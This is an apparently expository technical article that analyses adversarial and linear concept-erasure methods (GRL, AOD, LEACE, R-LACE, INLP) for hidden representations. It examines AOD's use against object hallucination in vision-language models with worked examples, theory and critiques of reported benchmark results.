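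However, the removal was far from complete. On the Amazon reviews, new classifiers predicted sentiment with 82.1% accuracy from the style part and 67.5% from the content part, compared with 51.2% for always guessing the more common label. The content part's gain over guessing was more than half of the style part's, although John and colleagues describe its accuracy as slightly better than guessing.

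Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a GRL to named concepts in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*. They started with a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts human-readable attributes of an image, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those attributes. The vectors that represent the attributes often change with the background. To prevent this, they added an encoder for everything that isn't an attribute. An adversary behind a GRL predicts the species from this encoder's output, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the output and the attribute vectors. A decoder then rebuilds the network's features from both.

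The design assumes anything that identifies the species is an attribute. But if some species usually appear over water, the adversary can also use the water to identify them. The reversed gradient would then push the background out of the non-attribute part, and the decoder could recover it only from the attribute vectors, which the method is meant to keep free of background.

The full method still did well when the test birds appeared on random new backgrounds. It identified the species correctly 64.1% of the time, against 60.2% for the model it was built on. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the GRL, because the method also pulls the vectors for each attribute toward a common average, and Cai and colleagues removed components only in tests without a background change. In those tests, removing both the adversary and the dependence penalty lowered species accuracy from 79.8% to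 79.6%, well within the margin of error. On a dataset of faces the drop was larger, from 50.1% to 46.8%.

### How AOD trains the direction

All of these encoders can change their features during training, so they can move information from one part to another. AOD can't move information this way because it can change only the direction $v$, which sets the line it separates from the rest of the hidden-state space. If the evidence for a label is spread over many directions, most of it stays in the residual whatever $v$ is.

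Cheng and colleagues trained and tested AOD mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. POPE has three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ in the absent objects they use. One set uses random objects, another uses common objects, and the third uses objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The researchers took the model's hidden state from layer 24 and labeled it 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

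They used 80% of each hallucination benchmark to learn the direction and the other 20% to test it. For all of POPE, that is 7,200 training questions and 1,800 test questions. The labels are unbalanced because the models are usually right. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, answers 84.5% of the questions correctly, so only about 1,100 of its 7,200 training states would have label 0. With these proportions, the best constant guess has a loss of 0.43, compared with 0.69 on balanced data. An adversary with a loss of 0.5 would therefore be doing worse than a constant guess, although on balanced data it would have found some of the signal.

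In the notation used for the GRL, with $\phi$ for the classifier's weights and $\psi$ for the adversary's, the objective is

$$\min_{v,\,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;\big[L_c(v,\phi) - \lambda L_a(v,\psi)\big], \qquad \lVert v\rVert = 1.$$

$L_c$ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the projected component, and $L_a$ is the adversary's on the residual. The GRL sits between the residual and the adversary, so each training step changes $v$ in the same way as any other encoder weight. AOD then rescales the result:

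$$v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This returns $v$ to length 1, which keeps the split exact. If $v$ grew to length 1.2, then $(x\cdot v)v$ would be 1.44 times the true projection. Subtracting it would leave −0.44 times the projection in the residual, and the adversary could still use that to predict the label.

The three-layer classifier and adversary have a hidden size of 512. Cheng and colleagues trained them together with $v$ for five passes over the data, using the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 states. They held $\lambda$ at 1, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky raised it gradually. In Acuna and colleagues' tests on digits, Adam, a close relative of AdamW, diverged at learning rates above 0.001, the rate used here.

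These settings allow only about 145 updates on POPE, or about 115 if the 20% reserved for validation comes out of the same 7,200 states. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, the adversary's first layer alone has about two million weights. A high final loss could therefore come from an undertrained adversary.

### Why the split needs an adversary

The projected component and the residual are always orthogonal, but they can still contain the same information. For example, a hidden state might have two entries that both equal $s$, where $s$ is $+1$ when the model's answer is right and $-1$ when it is wrong. With $v = (1, 0)$, the projected component is $(s, 0)$ and the residual is $(0, s)$, so either one is enough to determine $s$. With $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the projected component is $(s, s)$ and the residual is $(0, 0)$, which contains no information about $s$.

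The classifier can reach a loss near zero with either direction, so its loss is little help in choosing between them. The adversary's loss is more useful because it is near zero for $(1, 0)$, while for $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ the adversary can do no better than a constant guess.

At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary becomes an ordinary probe, and only the classifier affects the direction. For a given $v$, the classifier's input depends on $x$ only through the score $x\cdot v$, so the whole predictor has the form

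$$p = f(x\cdot v),$$

where $f$ is a curve that the three-layer network fits.

Cheng and colleagues say that AOD becomes a standard linear probe at $\lambda = 0$, which is nearly right. If $f$ rises steadily, the predictor ranks the hidden states in the same order as a linear probe with the same direction. But $f$ can also be U-shaped. Suppose the score measures how strongly the model leans toward "yes" rather than "no", and the model is usually right when it leans strongly either way. The direction would then encode the model's answer, and $f$ could turn scores near zero into predictions of error, which no linear probe on this score could do.

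### Removing and doubling the component

Once training is finished, AOD uses $v$ to change the model's answers. For a hidden state $z$ at the chosen layer, it computes two altered versions,

$$z^{+} = z - \gamma\,(z\cdot v)\,v, \qquad z^{-} = z + \gamma\,(z\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. At $\gamma = 1$, the state $z^+$ is exactly the residual, and $z^-$ has twice the original component. For the earlier example with $z = (10, 5, 2)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, they are $(4, -3, 2)$ and $(16, 13, 2)$.

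Cheng and colleagues call $z^+$ the factual state and $z^-$ the hallucinatory one, but the formulas give the same result for $v$ and $-v$, so neither sign corresponds to hallucination. Doubling the component strengthens whatever effect it already has, so the result is more hallucinatory only if the component was already pushing the model toward hallucination.

The model turns each altered state into *logits*, one number per possible next token, where a higher number means a more probable token. *Contrastive decoding* combines the two sets:

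$$\ell_{\text{final}} = (1+\beta)\,\ell^{+} - \beta\,\ell^{-}.$$

Suppose an object is absent but the unaltered model gives "yes" a logit of 1.5 and "no" a logit of 1.0. Removing the component changes them to 1.0 and 1.2, and doubling it changes them to 2.0 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the final logits are $2\cdot 1.0 - 2.0 = 0$ for "yes" and $2\cdot 1.2 - 0.8 = 1.6$ for "no". If these are the only two options, removal alone gives "no" a probability of 55%, and the contrast raises it to 83%. To keep the text coherent, AOD applies the contrast only to tokens that are already fairly probable after removal. Other tokens keep their logits from $z^+$.

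In this example the logits change in proportion to the component, so the contrast is equivalent to multiplying the component by $-2\beta$. This reverses the component at $\beta = 0.5$, and reverses and doubles it at $\beta = 1$. A single pass with $\gamma = 1 + 2\beta$ would do the same. A real network is not linear, so the two methods are only approximately equivalent, but some of the benefit of contrastive decoding could come just from a stronger change along $v$.

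In the tests, $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 and $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while setting either to 5 damaged the model's answers. Contrastive decoding takes 2.2–2.3 times as long as running the unaltered model. Removing the component in a single pass takes about 10% longer than the unaltered model.

### Results on hallucination and general ability

Cheng and colleagues tested AOD on three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. Besides POPE, they used AMBER, which also has yes/no questions about the attributes of objects and the relations between them, and CHAIR, the percentage of image captions that mention at least one absent object. They checked general ability on several other benchmarks, including MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at an image. For these they reused the direction from POPE. The table gives each score without and with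 AOD.

| Model | POPE | AMBER | CHAIR (lower is better) | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.5 → 90.9 | 78.6 → 86.7 | 15.3 → 13.3 | 32.6 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.0 → 94.6 | 80.6 → 86.8 | 8.4 → 5.0 | 58.9 → 63.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.1 → 91.4 | 91.3 → 95.0 | 6.9 → 5.6 | 55.8 → 60.2 |

On POPE, AOD eliminated 41% to 51% of the models' errors. With 1,800 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.7 points, so chance can't explain gains of this size. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences between AOD and the other methods, although the scores are averages over four runs.

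The reported results may be somewhat too high because of how the layer and other settings were chosen. According to the main text, these choices came from ablation studies, which used POPE, but according to the appendix, they were based on validation data. In the comparison of layers, LLaVA and Qwen were most accurate at layer 24, with 90.9% and 94.6%, the same values as in the main results. If that comparison used the test questions, the layer was chosen on the same data used to evaluate it. InternVL's results depend less on the choice of layer, since its accuracy stayed above 91% from layer 16 onward.

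The improvement on MMStar is surprising for a method that removes part of the hidden state. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the direction represents the model's reliance on language habits at the expense of the image. But in their tests, the two most similar competing methods also improved MMStar scores, by 0.3 to 3.2 points, so some of the gain may not depend on adversarial training.

### How much of the lead belongs to the direction

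The strongest competing method on POPE was *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which replaces tokens instead of subtracting a direction. It trains a three-layer network on whole hidden states to detect when a model is about to mention an object that isn't in the image. When the network flags an object, the method goes back to the token in the sentence where the model was least confident, replaces it with the model's next most likely token, and generates the rest of the sentence again. It makes up to five such attempts, then replaces the object word itself.

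Activation Steering Decoding (ASD), another competing method, is closer to AOD. It shifts hidden states along a mean-difference direction, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as a source for their own contrastive decoding. They also tested a single-pass version of AOD, which removes the component along $v$ but skips the contrastive decoding. The POPE accuracies were as follows.

| Model | ASD | TruthPrInt | AOD, single pass | AOD, contrastive |
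|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 88.3 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.5 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.4 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

AOD's full version beats TruthPrInt by 1.1 to 2.4 points, but contrastive decoding adds 1.9 to 2.8 points. Without it, AOD is slightly behind on two models and slightly ahead on the third. On AMBER, AOD's single-pass version is 0.7 points behind TruthPrInt on LLaVA, 0.1 ahead on Qwen and 0.7 ahead on InternVL. The direction accounts for most of AOD's improvement over the unaltered models, but there is no evidence that it contributes to the lead over TruthPrInt.

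AOD's lead over TruthPrInt is hard to interpret. Duan and colleagues built TruthPrInt for captions, where it can revise earlier tokens. A one-word answer has no earlier tokens, so TruthPrInt can only replace the answer. In Duan and colleagues' CHAIR test, TruthPrInt reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mention an absent object from 19.6% to 10.3%. In later tests by Cheng and colleagues, it reduced the share only from 15.3% to 14.1%, while AOD reached 13.3%. The different starting shares show that the two setups differed, but TruthPrInt may also have run with unsuitable settings in the later tests.

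ASD is a better comparison for judging the direction, since both methods steer hidden states and contrast the results. AOD beats it on POPE by 2.6 points for LLaVA, 3.1 for Qwen and 6.0 for InternVL. This is the best evidence that adversarial training finds a more useful direction than the difference between class means, but it isn't conclusive, because AOD also scales its change by the size of each state's component along $v$, and its settings were tuned on POPE. To isolate the effect of the direction, one could run AOD's inference step with the mean-difference direction in place of $v$, keeping the layer, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the same.

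### Changing λ and the number of examples

Setting $\lambda$ to zero tests the adversary's contribution more directly, because the rest of the method stays the same. Cheng and colleagues got the best results at $\lambda = 1$ and significantly lower POPE and AMBER scores at 0 and 0.1. They plot the POPE accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The paper gives one figure for general ability with little or no gradient reversal, a score of about 59.2 for Qwen on MMStar. The main text describes general ability as degraded at $\lambda = 0$, while the appendix says it remains high. Both descriptions fit because 59.2 is slightly above the unaltered model's 58.9 but well below the 63.0 that AOD reached in the main results. If the other settings were the same, almost all of the MMStar improvement depended on the reversed gradient. With 1,500 questions, the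 standard error is about 1.3 points, so the 3.8-point gap is probably real, but it comes from a single model and benchmark.

AOD also works with few training examples. With 600, Qwen reached 93.6% on POPE, one point below its best result. Beyond 1,800, the scores hardly changed, with LLaVA at 90.6% and InternVL at 91.2%.

The result for 600 examples is hard to reconcile with the training settings. Five passes in batches of 256 make at most 15 updates, and AdamW changes each entry of $v$ by at most about the learning rate, 0.001, per update. Qwen's hidden state has about 3,600 entries, so one update can turn $v$ by at most $0.001\cdot\sqrt{3600} = 0.06$ radians, or 3.4 degrees. Fifteen updates can therefore turn it by about 50 degrees, but a random direction in a space this large is almost 90 degrees from any given target.

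If $v$ started at random, it therefore stayed at least about 40 degrees from the direction it was moving toward, yet the model's accuracy was within a point of its best. Training may have begun from a better direction, or the runs with fewer examples may have used more passes. If neither is true, the improvement on POPE doesn't require a precise $v$, and many directions might work nearly as well. Running the inference step with the untrained starting direction would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

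## Which direction solves the minimax game

Cheng and colleagues trained AOD's direction by gradient descent but didn't derive which direction the training should reach. For two classes and a linear adversary, a short proof shows that only the mean-difference direction leaves the adversary no information it can use to predict the label. Computing this direction takes two averages and a subtraction. The classifier's loss instead favors the direction that best predicts the label, and the reversal strength $\lambda$ sets the compromise between the two.

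### Equal class means defeat a linear adversary

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved the theorem behind this result, which is that a representation has *linear guardedness* for a label exactly when the mean representation is the same for every class. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of the label achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

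If the class means are equal and the loss is convex, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. A linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean, so equal means give every class the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score. A constant predictor that always outputs this score therefore does at least as well.

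Equal means are also necessary, which is easiest to show for a logistic probe. Start with the best constant guess, where the weights are zero and the output is $\pi$, the share of examples with label 1. The gradient for one example is $(p-y)\,x$, so the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi - y)\,x] = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

If the class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step against it beats the constant guess.

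Now apply the theorem to the residual. Write $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the gap between the class means. Subtracting the projection onto $v$ changes the gap to

$$\delta - (\delta\cdot v)\,v,$$

which is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $\delta$. A linear adversary therefore fails completely only when $v$ is the mean-difference direction or its negative. If AOD's direction works better than the mean difference, the advantage must come from the classifier's loss, the adversary's nonlinearity, or the details of training.

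The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose the residual is a single number. For label 1, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. For label 0, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression gives the number no weight. Yet a rule that predicts label 1 whenever the number is positive is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank one class above the other even when their means are equal.

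### Two classes in the plane

The two aims of adversarial disentanglement conflict even with two-dimensional hidden states. In one example, two equally common Gaussian classes have means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the mean gap is $(2, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The mean-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. The projected component is then the first number, which gives an accuracy of 84.1%. The residual is the second number, whose distribution is the same in both classes, so every predictor that uses it has 50% accuracy.

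The best linear predictor, or *linear discriminant*, has the direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$, which here is parallel to $(5, -4)$. A predictor that uses the component along this direction is 95.2% accurate. But the residual varies along $(4, 5)$, where the class means still differ, so a predictor trained on the residual is 68.0% accurate.

To see why the discriminant uses the second number at all, write the two numbers as

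$$x_1 = \pm 1 + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the correlated noise. The second number alone contains no information about the class, but it is a good measurement of the noise in the first. Subtracting $0.8\,x_2$ from $x_1$ leaves the class signal unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6. An accurate predictor therefore needs the second number. But once $v$ tilts toward it, $v$ no longer matches the mean difference, and some of the class signal in the first number stays in the residual.

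*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that correlated noise tilts the weights of logistic regression and support vector machines in the same way.

For the mean-difference direction, the component gives 84.1% accuracy and the residual gives 50%, but the full hidden state gives 95.2%. The other 11 points come from combining the two parts, which neither predictor can do because each receives only one. An adversary at 50% therefore doesn't show that the component contains all the hidden state's information about the label.

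### What λ does to the solution

For a given $\lambda$, the solution is the $v$ that minimizes $L_c - \lambda L_a$ when the classifier and the adversary are both fully trained. In the plane, a numerical search over angles can find it. Three-layer networks would give the same results here, because both parts of the state are Gaussian with equal variances in the two classes, which makes a linear rule optimal.

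| $\lambda$ | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy on the component | Accuracy on the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7° | 95.2% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 34.0° | 94.9% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 26.6° | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| 10 | 2.3° | 84.9% | 51.6% |
| Very large | 0° | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the value that AOD uses, the direction is less than 5 degrees from the discriminant, and the adversary still recovers most of the concept information that an ordinary probe would have left behind. Real hidden states have a different covariance, so the angle could be larger or smaller for them. Still, setting $\lambda = 1$ doesn't by itself mean that the two aims have equal influence on the direction.

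In this example, the optimal $v$ differs from the mean difference for every finite $\lambda$. Tilting $v$ away from the mean difference by a small angle $\varepsilon$ lowers the classifier's loss in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the adversary's loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt improves the objective.

The conflict disappears if the within-class noise has the same variance in every direction, because the discriminant and the mean difference then coincide. More generally, if the noise's largest variance along any direction is $\kappa$ times its smallest, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$. In the example $\kappa$ is 9, so the angle could have been at most 53 degrees. With $\kappa = 10{,}000$ it could be almost 89 degrees.

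One can also move between the two directions without an adversary. Sadeghi and Becker used the formula

$$v \propto (\Sigma_W + \tau I)^{-1}\delta,$$

which gives the discriminant at $\tau = 0$ and approaches the mean difference as $\tau$ grows. In the plane, $\tau = 0.19$ gives the same direction as $\lambda = 1$, and $\tau = 0.6$ gives the same direction as $\lambda = 2$. In higher dimensions the two methods can take different paths between the same endpoints.

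The better direction depends on the purpose. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction, from which the concept is easiest to read, a *filter*, and the mean difference, along which the hidden states move when the concept changes, a *pattern*. It argues that the pattern specifies a concept better. In its tests on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter toward the pattern.

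### Reading along one direction and subtracting along another

In AOD, $v$ determines both which number to read from the hidden state and along which line to subtract it. The worked example shows that the best directions for these two jobs differ. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", uses a separate vector for each. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta,$$

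where $\mu$ is the mean of all the states. It reads along the discriminant $w$ and subtracts along the mean difference $\delta$. The fraction is larger by exactly 1 at $\mu_1$ than at $\mu_0$, so the subtraction moves both class means to the same point and the theorem applies.

Almost any other $w$ would also make the means coincide. Belrose and colleagues prove that this $w$ changes the hidden states least, in mean squared distance, among all maps that make the means coincide by multiplying the state by a matrix and adding a constant. An orthogonal projection moves each state to the nearest point of a particular subspace, but linear guardedness only requires the map to remove $\delta$, not to land in that subspace. The map with this $w$ is an *oblique projection*, because it subtracts along a line that isn't perpendicular to the subspace where the result lies.

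In the plane the formula becomes $r(x) = (0.8\,x_2,\; x_2)$. For the state $(1.5, 1)$, LEACE computes $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$ and subtracts it from the first coordinate, which leaves $(0.8, 1)$. The orthogonal projection leaves $(0, 1)$. LEACE achieves both aims here, since the number it computes gives 95.2% accuracy and the remaining state, which depends only on $x_2$, gives 50%. It also changes the states less than the orthogonal projection does, with a mean squared change of 1.36 instead of 2.

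The two parts of LEACE's split are uncorrelated, and in this Gaussian example they are also independent within each class. The remainder therefore can't help cancel noise in the number LEACE computes, so the 11 points that the orthogonal split lost are now in the part LEACE removes. Marks and Tegmark divide the two jobs similarly, taking the mean difference as the truth direction but correcting it with the covariance to classify statements.

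Unlike orthogonal projection, oblique projection can lengthen a hidden state. In the example, it moves $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 1)$, which is 28% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the states at some layers grew without limit and the outputs became invalid. They fixed this by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising.

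Those experiments removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a token is a noun or a verb, from the input to each layer. The table gives the loss on new text in bits per byte. SAL is an earlier method that uses orthogonal projection. With two classes, it is identical to subtracting the mean difference.

| Model | Unaltered | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
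| LLaMA-13B | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |

Removing a random subspace of the same size left all three losses unchanged, so the damage is specific to the concept. SAL made the models worse than a predictor that ignores the context and uses only token frequencies, which has a loss of 2.90. If Belrose and colleagues had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. SAL also doesn't restore the overall mean of the states, so the angle of the projection may not explain the whole difference. AOD also subtracts orthogonally, so its intervention may change more of the hidden state than necessary.

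### R-LACE plays the game over projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, had already posed linear removal as a minimax game:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\; \theta\cdot P x_n\big).$$

A linear predictor with weights $\theta$ minimizes the loss $\ell$, while $P$ maximizes it by projecting a fixed number of dimensions out of the states. When $P$ removes a single direction $v$, $P = I - vv^\top$, and $Px$ is the residual. This is AOD's game with a linear adversary and no classifier, which corresponds to a very large $\lambda$.

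The game has an exact solution for squared loss. The optimal direction to remove is the covariance between the hidden state and the label, which for two classes is the direction of the difference between the class means. Once it is removed, the remaining hidden state does not covary with the label, so the predictor's best choice is $\theta = 0$. No other $P$ can push the loss higher, because the predictor can always set its weights to zero. There are also exact solutions for a family of objectives called Rayleigh quotients.

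They found no formula for logistic loss, so they proposed R-LACE, which replaces the set of projections with its convex hull (the matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum) and alternates gradient steps for $P$ and $\theta$. The alternation converged unevenly, as the spiraling updates described earlier would suggest. At intervals they froze $P$, trained a predictor to convergence on the projected states, and kept the projection that worked best. The guardedness theorem later gave a formula for two classes, since the mean difference also solves the logistic game. Belrose and colleagues found that R-LACE removed the concept almost perfectly but took roughly 100 times as long as LEACE.

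An older method, INLP, removes the discriminant instead. It trains a probe, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats. In the plane, its first step would leave a residual that can be classified with 68.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on short biographies passed through BERT, a language model from 2018. They reduced the states to 300 dimensions, removed gender, and then predicted gender and profession with linear classifiers.

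| Method | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy, so removing one well-chosen direction reduced gender accuracy to chance, while removing the direction of a nearly perfect probe barely changed it. R-LACE shows that removing a single direction can stop a linear predictor from recovering gender. Researchers had earlier concluded that gender occupies many directions, because many orthogonal probes can separate the same classes in a high-dimensional space.

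The same game can locate a concept as well as erase it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of entities such as cities and people in Llama-2-7B. They run R-LACE's game for each attribute and treat the removed subspace as the attribute's representation. They describe it as the subspace that the probe uses for its predictions, but that description fits the discriminant better. In the plane, a probe uses $(5, -4)$, while the game removes $(1, 0)$.

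### A nonlinear adversary

AOD's adversary is a three-layer network, so it can sometimes predict the label even when the class means are equal. Suppose one number in the residual averages zero in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 for label 1 and 2 for label 0. A linear predictor gains nothing from this number, but a nonlinear one can be right 66.1% of the time by predicting label 1 when the number is between −1.36 and 1.36 and label 0 otherwise.

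A nonlinear predictor can combine differences like this across dimensions. If a hidden state consists of eleven independent numbers of this kind, the mean difference is zero, so linear guardedness holds before any direction is removed. But removing any one direction leaves ten dimensions with unequal variances, and the best nonlinear predictor is 93.4% accurate on them.

In general, every predictor fails only if the residual has the same distribution in both classes. A single direction usually can't achieve this. In a state with 4,096 entries, choosing $v$ means choosing 4,095 independent numbers, and giving the residual the same mean in both classes imposes 4,095 conditions, which leaves no freedom in $v$. Equal covariances would impose about 8.4 million more conditions, and the distributions could still differ in other ways.

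Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove one direction from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy on whether a word had a male or female association fell from 100% to about 50%, but a network with one hidden layer and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel were both still more than 90% accurate. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden state could contain the label in encrypted form.

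Removing a probe's direction can leave even more information about the label behind. In an example from *LEACE*, the states $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have label 1, while $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ have label 0. The second number minus the first is $1$ for label 1 and $-1$ for label 0, so a probe that computes this difference is always right. Removing its direction leaves a residual that depends only on the sum of the two numbers, which is $3$ or $-1$ for label 1 and $1$ or $-3$ for label 0. A linear predictor gets at most three of the four labels right from the sum, but a nonlinear one gets all four.

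With a nonlinear adversary, the best direction to remove may no longer be the mean difference. Suppose the state contains two independent numbers. The first has class means of $0.2$ and $-0.2$ and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, so it is the mean-difference direction. The second has the same mean in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in one class and 2 in the other. Removing the first number defeats a linear adversary but leaves a nonlinear one with 66.1% accuracy. Removing the second instead limits every predictor to 57.9%.

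This is the best theoretical argument for AOD's adversarial training, because averaging the hidden states can't reveal such a direction. But the argument applies only when the classes differ in more than their means. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a three-layer adversary has no advantage over a linear one.

### Six hundred states in thousands of dimensions

All of these results assume unlimited data. AOD's small-sample test on Qwen2.5-VL used 600 states, each with about 3,600 entries. In 599 or more dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labeling of 600 points in general position, even a random one, and removing one direction still leaves about 3,599 dimensions. A linear adversary that trains for long enough can therefore reach a loss close to zero on these states for almost any $v$, so its training loss hardly depends on whether the direction is right.

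The mean difference of those same 600 states is an exception. Removing it makes the two sample means equal, so the theorem applies to the sample itself and no linear adversary can beat a constant guess on it. But almost any rotation of $v$, however small, makes the labels separable again. A fully trained linear adversary's loss is therefore close to zero for almost every direction and jumps to the constant guess's loss at the mean difference, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward it.

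The exception also does not automatically extend to new data. He and colleagues note that LEACE's guarantee holds on the sample used to fit it, but not necessarily on unseen examples. A linear probe fails on the fitting sample by construction, so its failure there is not evidence that the concept has been removed from other data.

The gap between the sample and the population can be large. Suppose the true class means are 2 apart, the noise has variance 1 in each of 3,600 dimensions, and the 600 states are split evenly between the labels. The sampling error in the estimated mean difference then has a length of about 4.9, more than twice the true distance between the means, and the estimate is about 68 degrees from the true direction. After the estimated direction is removed, a linear predictor gains nothing on the original 600 states, but one trained on enough new data would reach 82% accuracy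 on new residuals, compared with 84% if nothing were removed. This calculation is pessimistic if hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, because the sampling error is then smaller.

The discriminant needs even more data. When there are fewer states than dimensions, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, so $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ is undefined. Adding $\tau I$ makes the matrix invertible but moves the result closer to the mean difference. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE for their language models on about 4.2 million tokens.

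In AOD, brief training may be all that keeps the adversary from memorizing 600 states, since it gets about 15 updates with the published settings. After so few updates, its gradient reflects the patterns it learns first, not everything in the residual that predicts the label. Two adversaries with the same architecture and data could therefore lead to different directions if one trained for longer.

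## A signal removed and a signal hidden from one adversary

An adversary may fail to predict the label from a representation because the information is gone, because the adversary is too simple to detect the pattern, or because it wasn't trained for long enough. Whether a signal counts as removed therefore depends on which predictors researchers have tested.

Let $\mathcal V$ be a class of predictors that includes constant guesses, such as all linear predictors. The label information that this class can extract from a representation $z$ is

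$$I_{\mathcal V}(z) = L_0 - \min_{f\in\mathcal V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(z),\,y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $L_0$ is the loss of the best constant guess. The signal is removed relative to $\mathcal V$ when $I_{\mathcal V}(z)$ is zero. For linear predictors, this is the linear guardedness that LEACE achieves. Adding predictors to the class can only increase $I_{\mathcal V}$. If the class contains every function, $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the mutual information between $z$ and $y$, which is zero only when the two are statistically independent.

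Researchers can't check every predictor in a class, so they train a few and see how well they do. The training adversary's failure is the weakest evidence that the signal was removed, because it tests only one set of weights, trained while the representation was still changing. The evidence is stronger if a new predictor with the same architecture also fails after training on the finished representation. Even then, a more flexible predictor may succeed, as in the earlier example of two classes with equal means but unequal variances.

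A representation can still depend on the label even if every predictor trained on it fails. Suppose the representation consists of 20 numbers, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is 1 when an even number of them are $-1$. Any 19 of the numbers are independent of the label, so a predictor does no better than chance unless it uses all 20. Neural networks trained by gradient descent on a limited number of examples usually fail to learn such a rule, but anyone who knows the rule can find the label by counting the $-1$s.

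Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* that a predictor's success proves the representation still contains the label, but its failure may only mean that the predictor is weak or poorly trained.

### Demographic attributes in tweets

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether a GRL removes information about a tweet's author. The encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs one vector. A classifier used this vector to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary behind the GRL used the same vector to predict the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were a model's predictions, based on the author's location and vocabulary. Every dataset was balanced, so random guessing would give 50%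 accuracy.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell and then fluctuated around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary was 49.0% accurate and the new predictor was 56.0% accurate. The table also gives the new predictor's accuracy on encoders trained without an adversary.

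| Classifier's task and hidden attribute | Fresh predictor, no adversary in training | Fresh predictor, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points |

With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is 0.5 points, so chance can't explain the fresh predictors' success. Adversarial training did remove some information, eliminating 59% of the fresh predictor's advantage over guessing for sentiment and race, but only 16% for gender.

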